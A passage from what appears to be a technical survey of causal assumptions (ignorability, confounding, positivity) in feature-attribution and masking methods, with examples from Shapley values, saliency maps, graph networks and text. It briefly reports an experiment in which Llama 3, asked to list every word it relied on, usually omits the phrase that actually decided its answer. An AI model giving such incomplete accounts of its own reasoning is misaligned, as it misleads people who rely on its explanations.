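This has the form of an ignorability condition, with the label in place of the potential outcomes and the retained values in place of the full input. EVAL-X doesn't enforce it, and scored the encoding explanation higher than a harmless one that always kept the bottom right picture. The scores were −0.41 and −0.61, on a log-likelihood scale where higher is better. Puli and colleagues subtract a penalty for the dependence, which lowers the encoding explanation's score to −0.87 and leaves the harmless one's at −0.61.

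The same thing happens when a language model explains its own output. In one experiment, Llama 3 received reviews that described a day with one adjective and a film with another, followed by either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The prompt told it to include every word on which it based its selection. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but left out the closing phrase that determined which adjective applied.

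Explanations built using only the model's predicted labels can also do well on EVAL-X. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) constructs such explanations for film reviews, and with ten tokens per review they reach an accuracy of 83.7%.

#### Leakage from ordinary scores

Ignorability can fail even without a selector network. The Banzhaf values for "not very good" use all eight masks, so selection doesn't affect them. Suppose a tool then highlights the two words with the highest values, "good" and "very". The user reads "very good", which the model scores at 0.96, although it scores the full review at 0.10. Ignorability holds for the Banzhaf values but fails for this mask, because the tool used those values to choose it.

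Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, study this in medicine. SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM score features for or against one chosen class, so their top features leave out the evidence against it. In their example, a discharge summary gives a patient a 55% chance of returning to hospital, but without the word "denies" in "denies chest pain" the chance appears to be 80%. If the true label guides the choice of class, the selected features can predict that label better than the complete input. They call this label leakage, and prove that it can't happen on average when the method has no access to the true label. Using the model's own prediction therefore prevents leakage of the true label, but it can still make the predicted class look too likely for particular patients. They suggest ranking features by how well they preserve the probabilities of all classes together.

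### Masks that preserve the output

Researchers often test an explanation by greying out the pixels outside it and checking that the model's output stays about the same. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) argue that passing this test doesn't show that the retained pixels caused the original output, because the positions of the grey pixels can carry a signal of their own.

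They show this by searching for masks that support the wrong label. Their classifier gave a photograph of a bird a probability of at least 0.99 for "bird" and at most 0.00001 for "frog". They then optimised a ranking of the pixels for "frog", kept the top-ranked pixels unchanged and greyed out the rest. The probability of "frog", averaged over every possible number of retained pixels, was 0.71. For a photograph of a ship, the same procedure raised the probability of "cat" to 0.18. If a search can find pixels that support "frog" in a photograph of a bird, then finding pixels that support "bird" is weak evidence about why the classifier assigned that label.

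Gupta and colleagues therefore ask for two properties, which they borrow from logic. Let f be the model's probability for a label on the full image and g its average probability on the masked versions made for that label. A method is complete if g isn't much lower than f, and sound if g isn't much higher. The scores are g/f and f/g, each capped at 1, and a method gets its worst score over the labels. In one photograph the model gave "desk" 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. They compared their own method, with strong and weak smoothing of the mask, and an earlier one:

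| Method | g for "desk" | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong smoothing | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Weak smoothing | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Earlier method | 0.43 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

Weak smoothing would be the best choice on completeness alone, but its soundness is poor because it also raised the score for "desktop computer" from 0.13 to 0.29. The soundness check works rather like a placebo group, because running the same search for a label to which the model assigns low probability shows how much of the result comes from the search itself.

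In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) train a masking network that reads the classifier's internal activations. They warn that it can learn to exploit a fixed classifier, much as adversarial perturbations do. One defence is to keep training the classifier on masked images while the masking network learns. In their comparison, this reduced the error in locating objects from 35.7% to 33.4%. But the defence also changes the estimand. They acknowledge that the resulting masks show regions that any classifier might use, and may be inadequate for interpreting a specific one.

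### Whether distribution shift is a confounder

A confounder influences both the treatment and the outcome. König and colleagues give calendar time as an example from research on language models. Newer models have both newer architectures and training data that developers have tuned more closely to the benchmarks, so someone comparing old and new models can mistake an effect of the data for an effect of the architecture.

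Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks*, argue that masking experiments have a confounder too. They define an explanation as a subgraph, a subset of a graph's edges, and the usual test runs the network on that subgraph alone. One of their networks classifies graphs by whether a house, cycle or crane shape is attached to a random tree. When they gave it just the house, it assigned "house" a probability of 0.21, but a less informative subgraph of the same graph got 0.70. They attribute this to the distribution shift from the complete graphs used in training to bare subgraphs.

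Their causal graph has four variables: the full graph G, the subgraph Gₛ, the prediction Y and the distribution shift D.

G → Gₛ → Y

Gₛ ← D → Y

The second line is a back-door path. It could make the subgraph and the prediction correlate even if the subgraph had no effect, as the severity of an illness can do for a drug and recovery. The analyst can't measure D and therefore can't stratify on it, so Wu and colleagues turn to Judea Pearl's front-door adjustment. This requires an intermediate variable that carries the treatment's whole effect and that the confounder doesn't influence. They use a completed graph g*, which a generative network builds around the subgraph g so that the result resembles the training data:

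P(Y given do(g)) = Σ P(g* given g) × [Σ P(Y given g*, g′) × P(g′)]

Here do(g) means the analyst sets the subgraph to g. The outer sum runs over completed graphs and the inner sum over subgraphs g′.

The objection is that the arrow from D to Gₛ points the wrong way. No pre-existing unfamiliarity chooses the subgraph. Somebody deletes edges, and the deletion makes the graph unfamiliar, which then changes the output. The shift lies on the path from treatment to outcome:

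Gₛ → unfamiliar input → Y

Variables on that path are mediators, and their influence is part of the treatment's effect. If a blood-pressure pill causes nausea and patients therefore eat less salt, the resulting fall in blood pressure is part of the pill's total effect. By the same reasoning, 0.21 correctly measures the network's response to a bare house. It is a poor guide to how the network uses the house in a full graph, but not because of confounding.

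An appendix partly answers this by defining D as the training data, the network's weights and the explanation method combined. These exist before the subgraph, and an explanation method that reads the weights links the choice of subgraph to the output. That link would be a real back-door path across many trained networks, but within one network the weights are constant and can't produce a correlation. The method's choice of subgraph still poses the same selection problem as the searches and learned masks above, and random masks solve it.

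The front-door formula also simplifies for a fixed network. The network's prediction for a completed graph g* depends only on g*, so every defined term in the inner sum equals that prediction. The formula then reduces to the average output over completions of g, which is a conditional replacement rule. Wu and colleagues call this average, which the image method FIDO uses, biased under their causal assumptions, but for a single deterministic network it should agree with the front-door formula. If do(g) means giving the network the bare subgraph, one run is enough to find the effect.

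Their experiments still show that completing the graphs is useful. They ranked six explanation methods with each evaluation and compared the rankings with a reference, which was the known shapes for the first two datasets and the votes of 70 volunteers for the third. The rank correlations were:

| Dataset | Bare subgraphs | Completed graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Trees with shapes | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| Digits as graphs | −0.14 | 0.94 |
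| Film reviews as graphs | 0.66 | 0.71 |

These results favour one replacement rule over another, whether or not the shift is a confounder. Some of the improvement may also come from the generator. Its encoder takes the full graph as well as the subgraph, and the generator is trained to emphasise what distinguishes the classes, so a completion could restore information that the mask removed.

Calling distribution shift a confounder is misleading because it suggests that random masks would eliminate it. Randomisation removes confounding, but it doesn't prevent distribution shift. For example, deleting a molecule's bonds by fair coin flips can leave fragments that break the rules of chemistry and resemble nothing in the training data, and the network still has to produce an output for them.

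## Ignorability when features vary in observed data

An analyst can randomly mask a model's inputs only if they can run the model. Sometimes they have only records, such as a hospital's patient data from last year and the risk scores from a model it has since retired. They can still compare the scores of patients who differ in some feature, but nobody randomized those differences. Patients with high blood pressure also tend to be older, so the analyst can mistake an effect of age for an effect of blood pressure. The same problem can occur even when the analyst can run the model, because some attribution methods replace a removed feature with values that usually occur alongside the retained ones.

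### Two features that usually agree

Suppose a model takes two features, each 0 or 1, and returns the first: f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Each feature equals 1 in half the data, and the two agree in 90% of inputs. A thousand logged inputs would then look roughly like this:

| x₁ | x₂ | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 450 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 450 | 0 |

The mean output is 0.9 among inputs with x₂ = 1 and 0.1 among inputs with x₂ = 0, a difference of 0.8. But changing x₂ in any row and rerunning the model gives the same output, so the effect of x₂ is zero for every input.

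If we take x₂ as the treatment, both potential outcomes of an input equal its x₁. Ignorability fails because inputs with x₂ = 1 mostly have x₁ = 1, so their outputs would be high whatever value x₂ took. This association between x₁ and x₂ accounts for the entire 0.8 difference. Comparing only inputs with the same x₁ removes the difference, because the output is 1 for all 500 inputs with x₁ = 1 and 0 for the other 500, regardless of x₂.

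The adjustment works because the features disagree in 100 inputs. If they always agreed, no input with x₁ = 1 would have x₂ = 0, and a model that returned x₂ would have produced the same records. Running the model once on (1, 0) would then help more than collecting any number of records in which the features agree.

### Conditional and marginal Shapley values

A long dispute about Shapley values turns on this difference between observing a feature and setting it. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the two features have 0.5 to share. The marginal rule fills a gap from the whole dataset and the conditional rule only from matching inputs, which gives these average outputs:

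| Features retained | Marginal rule | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Under the marginal rule, adding x₂ never changes the output, so x₂ gets 0 and x₁ gets 0.5. Under the conditional rule, adding x₂ before x₁ raises the output by 0.4 and adding it after x₁ changes nothing, so x₂ gets 0.2 and x₁ gets 0.3. The 0.2 is correct as an effect of the mask, because retaining x₂ changes which values the rule draws for x₁, but it isn't an effect of x₂ on the model.

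Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the same model with features that always agree. The unused feature then gets 0.25, half of the total. They conclude that the marginal rule is the right one. They argue that a model's inputs cause its output, so an attribution should measure what happens when we set some inputs and leave the distribution of the others alone, as the marginal rule does. The original SHAP paper had proposed the conditional rule, which they consider wrong, and used the marginal rule only as an approximation that was easier to compute. They wrote partly to stop others from trying to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates.

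Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend the conditional rule, arguing that marginal draws produce unrealistic inputs and that an explanation should reflect the information a feature carries. They trained a network on census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. The marginal importance of sex fell to zero in the second version, while the conditional values remained similar for both. An auditor who relied on marginal values could clear the second version even though its decisions had barely changed.

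They also tested what conditional values measure. They took a model that predicts LSD use from use of ten other drugs, retrained it on each of the 1,024 subsets of features, and computed Shapley values from the accuracy of the retrained models. The results agreed with the conditional values of the original model. Conditional values can therefore show which features help to predict the label, even if the original model gets that information from other features.

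According to Sarpong and Commey, the marginal rule measures how the prediction would change if we forced a feature to take another value, and the conditional rule measures how the expected prediction changes when we observe the feature. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between the rules depends on the application, and they give an example favoring each.

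Their first example is a loan applicant who wants a lower predicted risk of default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set the top ones to the average, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This had to happen because their model was a logistic regression, where a feature's marginal value on the log-odds scale is its coefficient times its distance from the average. Setting the feature to its average changes the log-odds by exactly that amount. The test confirms what marginal values measure, but it doesn't show that an applicant could change one feature without changing others.

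The second example is a search for genes that influence a drug response. The response was simulated from 40 of 1,000 genes, using real measurements of gene activity. The model fitted to it was a linear one that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes because they spread credit to correlated genes that the model had left out. This helps a biologist choosing genes for further tests, but it can mislead someone debugging the model. In a health survey, conditional values credited body mass index for the mortality predictions of a model that had not received it as an input.

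In the audit for sex, a conditional score of 0.2 likewise shows that sex carries information about the prediction, but not whether the model uses a proxy for sex or a legitimate feature that differs between men and women. The marginal rule is better for questions about the model's own behaviour. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, a popular tool for models built from decision trees, use it by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

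### Effects from logged inputs and outputs

Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, estimate how each feature affects a model's output without assigning any inputs. They record the model's inputs and outputs, and take each feature in turn as the treatment. They weight the records to make the treatment as unrelated as possible to the other features, then estimate the treatment's effect on the output. They use six weighting methods from medical and social research.

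Khademi and Honavar assume strong ignorability, which combines ignorability with positivity, and warn that observational data can't verify it. For a deterministic model, however, ignorability can hold by construction. Once we fix x₋ⱼ, all the inputs except feature j, each potential outcome f(xⱼ, x₋ⱼ) is a constant and therefore independent of the observed value of feature j. Khademi and Honavar don't make this argument, but it follows from the definition of ignorability. Unlike the variables recorded in medicine, a model's inputs can be listed with a guarantee that none is missing.

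The log has to contain everything that affected the output. Earlier messages that a chatbot read but nobody saved can confound the comparison, and so can an unrecorded update to the model. For example, if a hospital installed a new version in March and its patients after March were older, the version would influence the scores and correlate with age.

Conditioning on all the other inputs makes positivity much harder to satisfy, because the values of feature j being compared must all be possible with the same x₋ⱼ. Fifty disagreements in each group were plenty with two binary features, but with 18 features, most of them continuous, almost every x₋ⱼ occurs only once, so the analyst has to use similar records and a statistical model to estimate the missing comparisons. Conditioning on fewer inputs improves overlap but can bring the confounding back.

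Khademi and Honavar's own results illustrate this. One of their networks predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease from age, gender and 16 measurements of the patient's voice. For four of the 18 features, the six weighting methods gave estimates in these ranges:

| Feature | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 15.20 | 16.81 |
| Gender | −2.37 | −1.48 |
| Jitter:RAP | −4,803.89 | 23,826.27 |
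| Jitter:DDP | −3,029.24 | 4,879.72 |

The methods agree closely on age, but they disagree even on the sign for the two jitter measurements, RAP and DDP, which describe small irregularities in the pitch of the voice. DDP is three times RAP by definition, so once we condition on one, the other can't vary. Apart from rounding, the records therefore contain no information about their separate effects. We could find those effects by running the network with one measurement changed and the other held fixed, though no real recording could produce such an input.

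Khademi and Honavar advise trusting an attribution when the methods largely agree. This is sensible advice, but agreement isn't sufficient, because all six methods use the same records. In the paper's synthetic data, three features are all close to 1 for one class and all close to −1 for the other. All three had significant effects under every method, but the estimates for the first ranged from 0.62 to 2.53. The data contain practically no inputs in which the first feature is near 1 and the second near −1, so we can't learn from them how the network would respond to such an input. A network that used only the first feature could classify these data almost perfectly.

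### High-level features

Users usually want explanations in terms of visible things, such as a bird's beak, rather than pixels. The argument for ignorability then fails, because a yes-or-no record of whether the bird has a hooked beak doesn't determine the classifier's output, as the pixels do. The bird's species influences its beak, wings, colours and even the background of the photograph, and the classifier may be using any of them.

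If an analyst has only observed photographs, conditioning on every pixel would remove the confounding but violate positivity, because the pixels determine whether the beak is hooked. Conditioning on a short list of other visible features leaves some variation in whether the beak is hooked, but the list may omit features the classifier uses, and these could still confound the estimate.

Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, describe the process with a causal graph:

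true label → high-level features → pixels → prediction

High-level features can also cause one another, as one symptom of a disease can lead to another. Two features with the same cause will both correlate with the prediction, even if only one of them affects the pixels that the classifier uses.

One method uses FCI, an algorithm that tests which variables are independent given others and finds the causal graphs that fit the results. FCI allows for unrecorded causes, so the method doesn't assume that the list of features is complete. It can classify each feature as a cause of the prediction, a possible cause, or a variable that only shares a hidden cause with the prediction. The method assumes that every independence in the data reflects a missing causal link and not two effects that happen to cancel.

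A test of the method used generated images of bars, circles and triangles, and a classifier that relied only on the vertical and horizontal bars. A horizontal bar made a triangle more likely. Triangles appeared in about 62% of images with a horizontal bar and 17% of those without one, so they correlated with the prediction although they didn't affect it. When the horizontal bar was left off the list of features, FCI still identified the vertical bar as a possible cause of the prediction, and the triangle as sharing a hidden cause with it. From this result, the analyst can also learn that a feature is missing from the list.

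The real images had no known correct answer to compare the results with. For a network that sorts birds into nine groups, FCI most consistently identified wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape as possible causes. LIME and SHAP highlighted regions of the bird, which can't separate wing shape from wing pattern because both occupy the same pixels.

For a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, FCI picked three lung findings, and Sani and colleagues call this reassuring because the findings are clinically relevant. But a finding can be relevant to the disease without the network using it. Some of the association may also come from how Sani and colleagues selected the images. All 120 comparison images came from patients whose reports listed no findings, so every image in the dataset with a recorded finding showed pneumonia.

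Changing pixels isn't enough to test claims about high-level features either. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, studied agents trained to play Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball score from behind. Attribution maps highlighted the tunnel, which seemed to show that the agent had learned to aim for it. They tested this by mirroring the wall in the game itself, which moved the tunnel to the other side, and the highlighting did not reliably follow it. The claim was about how the agent would respond to a tunnel elsewhere, and blurring the pixels around a tunnel only shows how the agent responds to a blur there. They recommend using attribution maps to suggest hypotheses and then testing those in the game.

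### Effects on the prediction and effects in the world

Janzing and colleagues distinguish a feature's true value, such as a patient's cholesterol level, from the number entered into the model. Predicting the effect of a change requires a causal account of the body only if the level itself changes, because the patient's blood pressure may then change too.

Confusing the two can make a correct attribution look absurd. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine patients who eat breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Their blood glucose is

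G = 85 + 0.4 × C + 40 × Y + noise

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams, Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. In their example, 15% of patients have diabetes. For a patient with a reading of 125, the probability of diabetes is about 47% after a breakfast with 40 grams of carbohydrate but only about 0.1% after one with 80 grams, because the larger breakfast already explains the reading. Carbohydrate therefore gets a negative conditional Shapley value, as if a large breakfast protected against diabetes.

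Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated until we condition on glucose, which both of them raise. Conditioning on a common effect creates an association between its causes, which statisticians call collider bias. Martin and Haufe remove it by setting the other features instead of observing them. For a feature Xⱼ and a set S of other features, their causal context Shapley values use

E(Y given Xⱼ, do(S)) − E(Y given do(S))

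If we set a patient's glucose to 125 by intervention, the reading is no longer evidence of whether the patient has diabetes. The carbohydrate in the patient's breakfast isn't evidence either, so it gets a score of zero.

That answer is right for diabetes itself but would be wrong for a good diagnostic model, which should lower its estimate when we raise the carbohydrate figure and leave the glucose figure unchanged. The negative effect on the model's output is therefore real. The new scores are also not effects of changing the feature itself, since the formula still treats Xⱼ as observed. Glucose keeps a positive score because it is a symptom of diabetes, although raising a patient's glucose would not cause diabetes in this example.

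Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, give a case in which two explanatory variables, the content of an original video and that of an unauthorised copy, are always identical. They argue that all the credit for an outcome belongs to the original, because changing it would have changed the copy. This seems right for credit for outcomes in the world. But if a recommendation model receives just the copy's file, only edits to that file change the model's output.

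#### Causal Shapley values

Other methods combine the two kinds of effect. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps the model's output as the outcome but lets an intervention on one feature change the others, as it would in the world. The scores then depend on why the features agree. For the model that returns x₁ and the input (1, 1), they are:

| Reason that x₁ and x₂ agree | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
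|---|---|---|
| A common cause | 0.5 | 0 |
| x₁ causes x₂ | 0.5 | 0 |
| x₂ causes x₁ | 0.3 | 0.2 |

If x₁ and x₂ share a common cause, setting x₂ does not change x₁, so the scores equal the marginal values. If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 makes x₁ equal to 1 90% of the time, and the scores equal the conditional values. The records are identical in all three cases, so the analyst has to learn the direction of cause and effect from another source.

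*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier methods of this kind still misallocate credit. Some add causes before their effects in every ordering, so a cause never gets credit for working in combination with its own effect. Others give all the credit to the features at the start of the graph and none to later ones. For example, a person's savings depend on their spending as well as their income, and savings should get the credit for the part due to spending.

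DAG-SHAP intervenes on the arrows between features instead of on the features. Suppose income affects a loan score directly and through savings. An intervention on the arrow from income to savings changes savings as if income had been different, while the model still receives the actual income, so the two routes can be separated. The method requires a correct causal graph of the features and enough information to predict how each feature responds to its causes. Ignorability therefore becomes an assumption about people's finances again, even though the model is fully known.

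In *Position*, Karimi (2026) argues that this dependence is unavoidable and that explainable AI is "causality in disguise". On this view, researchers disagree about explanations because they have not tried to find the causal model that would resolve their disagreement. Karimi separates questions about the world ("Why are most successful applicants male?"), questions about the model, such as how a network works internally, and questions about a decision ("How can I change my loan rejection?"), then proves that the true causal model is enough to answer all of them.

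The theorem is less informative than it sounds, because Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model. The sorting of questions is more useful, because it shows which ones need a causal model of the world. A bank asking how its loan model responds to inputs doesn't need one, because the causal model for that question is the program itself, which the bank already has. A rejected applicant considering a second job does need one, because the job would raise their income but might also change their employment record, and a good answer has to predict both changes before applying the loan model.

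### When statistical and causal irrelevance coincide

A score of zero also has several possible meanings. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, define irrelevance in several ways, including these:

| Type of irrelevance | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Functional | The model's output never depends on the feature |
| Marginal statistical | The feature and the outcome are independent |
| Conditional statistical | The feature adds no information once we know all the others |
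| Causal | Setting the feature leaves the distribution of the outcome unchanged |

In the two-feature example, x₂ is marginally associated with the model's output but irrelevant to it in every other sense. Raskutti and colleagues prove that marginal statistical irrelevance and causal irrelevance coincide under the drug trial's conditions of ignorability (the feature's values are randomised), consistency (each recorded outcome is the potential outcome for the value received) and positivity (every value under comparison can occur).

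A feature can be causally irrelevant in this sense and still have large individual effects. Gao and Zhao describe an outcome that is the product of two independent variables, each −1 or +1 with equal probability. Whatever value we give the first variable, the outcome is equally likely to be −1 or +1, so the first variable is irrelevant both statistically and causally. Yet flipping it always reverses the outcome. An average effect of zero in a randomised experiment therefore doesn't prove that a model's output doesn't depend on a feature.

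Another theorem gives conditions under which functional and conditional statistical irrelevance coincide in logged data, apart from inputs that have no chance of occurring. The outcome must be a deterministic and sufficiently regular function of the features, and the feature must still be able to vary when all the others are fixed. The output of a fixed model satisfies the first requirement automatically. The second is a form of positivity. Raskutti and colleagues give an example where it fails, in which two features are always equal and the model returns their average. Each feature adds no information once we know the other, so an analyst could conclude from the records that the model ignores either one. But changing the input from (0, 0) to (2, 0) raises the output from 0 to 1.

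Conditioning can also hide an effect in the world. Suppose exercise affects the risk of a stroke only by lowering blood pressure. Once we know a patient's blood pressure, exercise adds no information about the risk, but taking up exercise would still reduce it.

A feature's causal Shapley value is zero if adding the feature makes no difference in any context, but it can also be zero because positive effects in some contexts cancel negative effects in others. Such cancellation is why the word "good" had an average effect of zero when each of the other words was kept with probability 0.625.

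Raskutti and colleagues also compared five attribution methods on ten images of a handwritten zero, five that the network classified with high confidence and five with low confidence. On the high-confidence images, saliency maps were almost blank. These maps use the gradient, which measures the response to tiny changes in a pixel, and the network's confidence was so high that tiny changes had almost no effect. Integrated gradients, which add up the gradient along a path from a baseline to the image, gave large scores on the same images. Changing a pixel slightly can therefore have little effect on the output even when replacing it entirely would matter.

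SHAP produced diffuse maps. MinSHAP, which uses a feature's smallest contribution in any context instead of its average, produced maps that showed the digit more clearly. The correct attributions for these images aren't known, so the clearer map isn't necessarily more accurate, and the authors expect that more computation could sharpen both. Both methods used the marginal rule, which replaces a digit's masked pixels with pixels from other images, and the result may not look like any digit the network saw in training.

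## Positivity and the masked inputs a model has never met

In a masking experiment, "positivity" can refer to three different requirements. First, the mask generator must be able to produce every mask that the analyst compares. Second, the analyst must draw enough of those masks. Third, the masked inputs should lie within the model's support, the region of inputs that resemble its training data. The analyst can guarantee the first by design and meet the second by using more computing time. A masked input that resembles nothing in the training data fails the third requirement, which depends on the network and may not be a form of positivity.

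### Masks the generator can produce

For a mask M that the generator draws, positivity requires

P(M = m given x) > 0, for every input x and every mask m under comparison

The estimand determines which masks are compared. The effect of removing "good" from "not very good" compares only two of the eight masks, so a tool that never runs the other six still satisfies positivity. Banzhaf and Shapley values use all eight.

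A generator can be random and still violate positivity. Suppose it always keeps exactly one of the three words, each with probability 1/3. The mean score is 0.90 when it keeps "good" and 0.45 when it keeps one of the others, a difference of +0.45. But "good" doesn't have that effect in any context. Two masks that differ only in whether they keep "good" keep different numbers of words, so this generator never produces both. The +0.45 combines the effect of adding "good" with the effect of removing another word.

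If a generator never produces a certain mask, drawing more samples won't help, and neither will weighting, because there are no runs with that mask to weight. Any generator that always hides the same number of patches has this problem. Even if the model were additive, you could estimate only the differences between the patches' effects, not the effects themselves. Changing the generator fixes this and usually takes a line of code, so the problem is easier to fix here than in the records of a clinic that always gives Medicine A to patients over 60.

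### Masks that turn up in the sample

With 20 features and fair coins, every mask has the same probability, 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. A thousand draws cover less than 0.1% of the masks. This is often enough to estimate an average over all contexts, just as a poll can describe a country after reaching a tiny share of its voters. But it reveals very little about inputs that are nearly complete. The number of masks that retain 18 or more features is

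C(20, 18) + C(20, 19) + C(20, 20) = 190 + 20 + 1 = 211

out of 1,048,576, so 1,000 draws should include about 0.2 of them. Roughly four samples in five will contain none.

Inverse-probability weights can't make up for the missing masks. Suppose the analyst has fair-coin runs but wants the average mask effect when each feature stays with probability 0.9. A mask that keeps k features then gets the weight

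(0.9/0.5)^k × (0.1/0.5)^(20−k) = 1.8^k × 0.2^(20−k)

This weight is about 127,000 for the full input and 0.00004 for a mask that keeps ten features. The 211 nearly complete masks make up 68% of the target distribution, but most samples of 1,000 contain none of them. The estimate then depends mainly on the few sampled masks that keep the most features. A common rule of thumb divides the number of draws by the mean squared weight, which is about 19,800 here, so 1,000 fair-coin draws are equivalent to about a twentieth of one draw from the target distribution.

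LIME's extra weight on masks near the full input can cause the same problem. If each removed feature divides the weight by nine, a mask that hides ten of 20 features has a weight about 3.5 billion times smaller than the full input's. *GLIME* (2023) attributes LIME's instability to such tiny weights. LIME's regression also penalises large coefficients, and this penalty dominates the result when the data have almost no weight. One version of GLIME draws its masks near the full input from the start. It approaches the same scores as LIME with far fewer samples.

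An analyst who only wants the effect of removing each feature from the full input does not need to sample. For 20 features, 21 runs of the model give every effect exactly.

Biostatisticians make a similar distinction between impossible and merely absent comparisons. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods*, call a violation structural when the treatment groups differ systematically, and random when it arises by chance in a finite sample or from a badly fitted model. A random violation leaves the average effect estimable but imprecise. The tutorial compares several remedies, all based on the propensity score e, a patient's probability of treatment given their recorded characteristics:

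| Remedy | What it does | What happens to the estimand |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Caps the extreme weights | Stays the same, but the estimate may be biased |
| Trimming | Drops patients whose e is close to 0 or 1 | Becomes the effect among the remaining patients |
| Overlap weights | Counts each patient in proportion to e(1 − e) | Becomes an effect mainly for patients who could have had either treatment |

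Under overlap weights, a patient with e = 0.5 counts for 0.25 and one with e = 0.99 counts for about 0.01. These remedies make sense when no more data can be collected. In the masking example, trimming the runs with the largest weights would discard the nearly complete inputs that the analyst was asking about, so it would be better to draw new masks.

### Overlap failure in observed text

Researchers who study existing documents can't sample new ones, and positivity, which they often call overlap, is especially easy to violate in text. The outcome they study is usually a person's behaviour rather than a model's output. For example, a researcher might ask whether positive reviews increase sales. The type of product may affect both the sentiment of its reviews and its sales, so the researcher needs to adjust for it. A convenient way is to adjust for a representation, which is a list of numbers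 that a language model produces from each review.

But the review also contains words like "loved" and "hated", which define the treatment. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) points out that overlap fails if we adjust for all of the text. The words determine whether the review is positive, just as a photograph's pixels determined whether the bird's beak was hooked.

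Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, prove a limit on how much overlap can survive. Let e be the probability of treatment given the representation, and let R be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve when predicting the treatment from it. For any margin α between 0 and 1/2,

P(α ≤ e ≤ 1 − α) ≤ R/α

This is because R is the average, over all documents, of the smaller of e and 1 − e. That value is at least α for every document in the overlap region, so the region can contain at most a share R/α of the documents. If a classifier can tell positive from negative reviews with a 1% error rate, at most 10% of the reviews can have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9.

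Their simulations show how severe the problem can be. In 1,000 sets of artificial documents with a true effect of 0.5, they summarised each document by its mix of topics and adjusted for the result in three ways:

| Adjustment | Documents with propensities outside 0.1 to 0.9 | Bias of the weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Topics from the full text | 99.98% | 0.090 |
| Topics after deleting the treatment words | 1.7% | 0.009 |
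| Topics with every linear trace of the treatment erased | almost none | 0.110 |

The last row has excellent overlap, but its bias is the same as with no adjustment. Confounders help predict the treatment, so erasing everything that predicts it erases the confounders too. The representation has to keep enough of the text to remove confounding but leave out the words that define the treatment.

They found the same pattern in real Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes. An existing method that used the full text gave only 2% to 6% of documents a propensity between 0.1 and 0.9. When they hid the sentiment words while training the language model and penalised extreme propensities, the share rose to between 87% and 98%.

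Overlap can deteriorate even when the text doesn't contain the treatment. Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, consider nurses' and doctors' notes, which can record confounders missing from a hospital's database, such as a patient's refusal to keep an oxygen mask on. The notes also contain many irrelevant words, and with enough of them a statistical model can separate treated from untreated patients almost perfectly. In their simulation, treatment depended on one hidden variable and overlap held by construction, but the analyst saw only noisy proxies for that variable. As the number of proxies grew, more of the estimated propensities fell below 0.03 or above 0.97.

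Zhang and Cai call this an observational-level positivity violation. The effect is still identifiable, but a treated patient with an estimated propensity of 0.03 gets a weight of about 33, so a few patients can determine the result. A sample that happens to miss the important masks has a similar problem. But with the sentiment words, the comparison is impossible at any sample size unless the researcher changes the representation.

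An analyst with only logged reviews and a model's scores can make the same mistake by adjusting for a representation of the whole review when estimating the effect of the word "good".

### Whether unfamiliar inputs violate positivity

A network returns a number for any input of the right shape, including a photograph with three quarters of its patches blacked out. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, explain that positivity is necessary because we can learn a treatment's effect only for the kinds of unit in which we can observe that treatment. They aren't discussing masks, but by their reasoning the blacked-out photograph doesn't violate positivity, because the analyst assigned the mask and recorded the response. Positivity doesn't require the training data to contain anything similar. Similarly, a drug trial can test a dose that no doctor has ever prescribed,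 and positivity holds as long as every kind of patient in the trial has some chance of getting it.

Whether positivity holds depends on which outcome we are interested in. Suppose a model predicts heart disease, and we set the cholesterol in a patient's record to 0. Positivity holds for the effect of the cholesterol entry on the model's output, because we can run the model on the changed record. It fails for the effect of cholesterol on the disease, because no living patient has a cholesterol of 0, so the training data contain no information about how often such patients develop heart disease.

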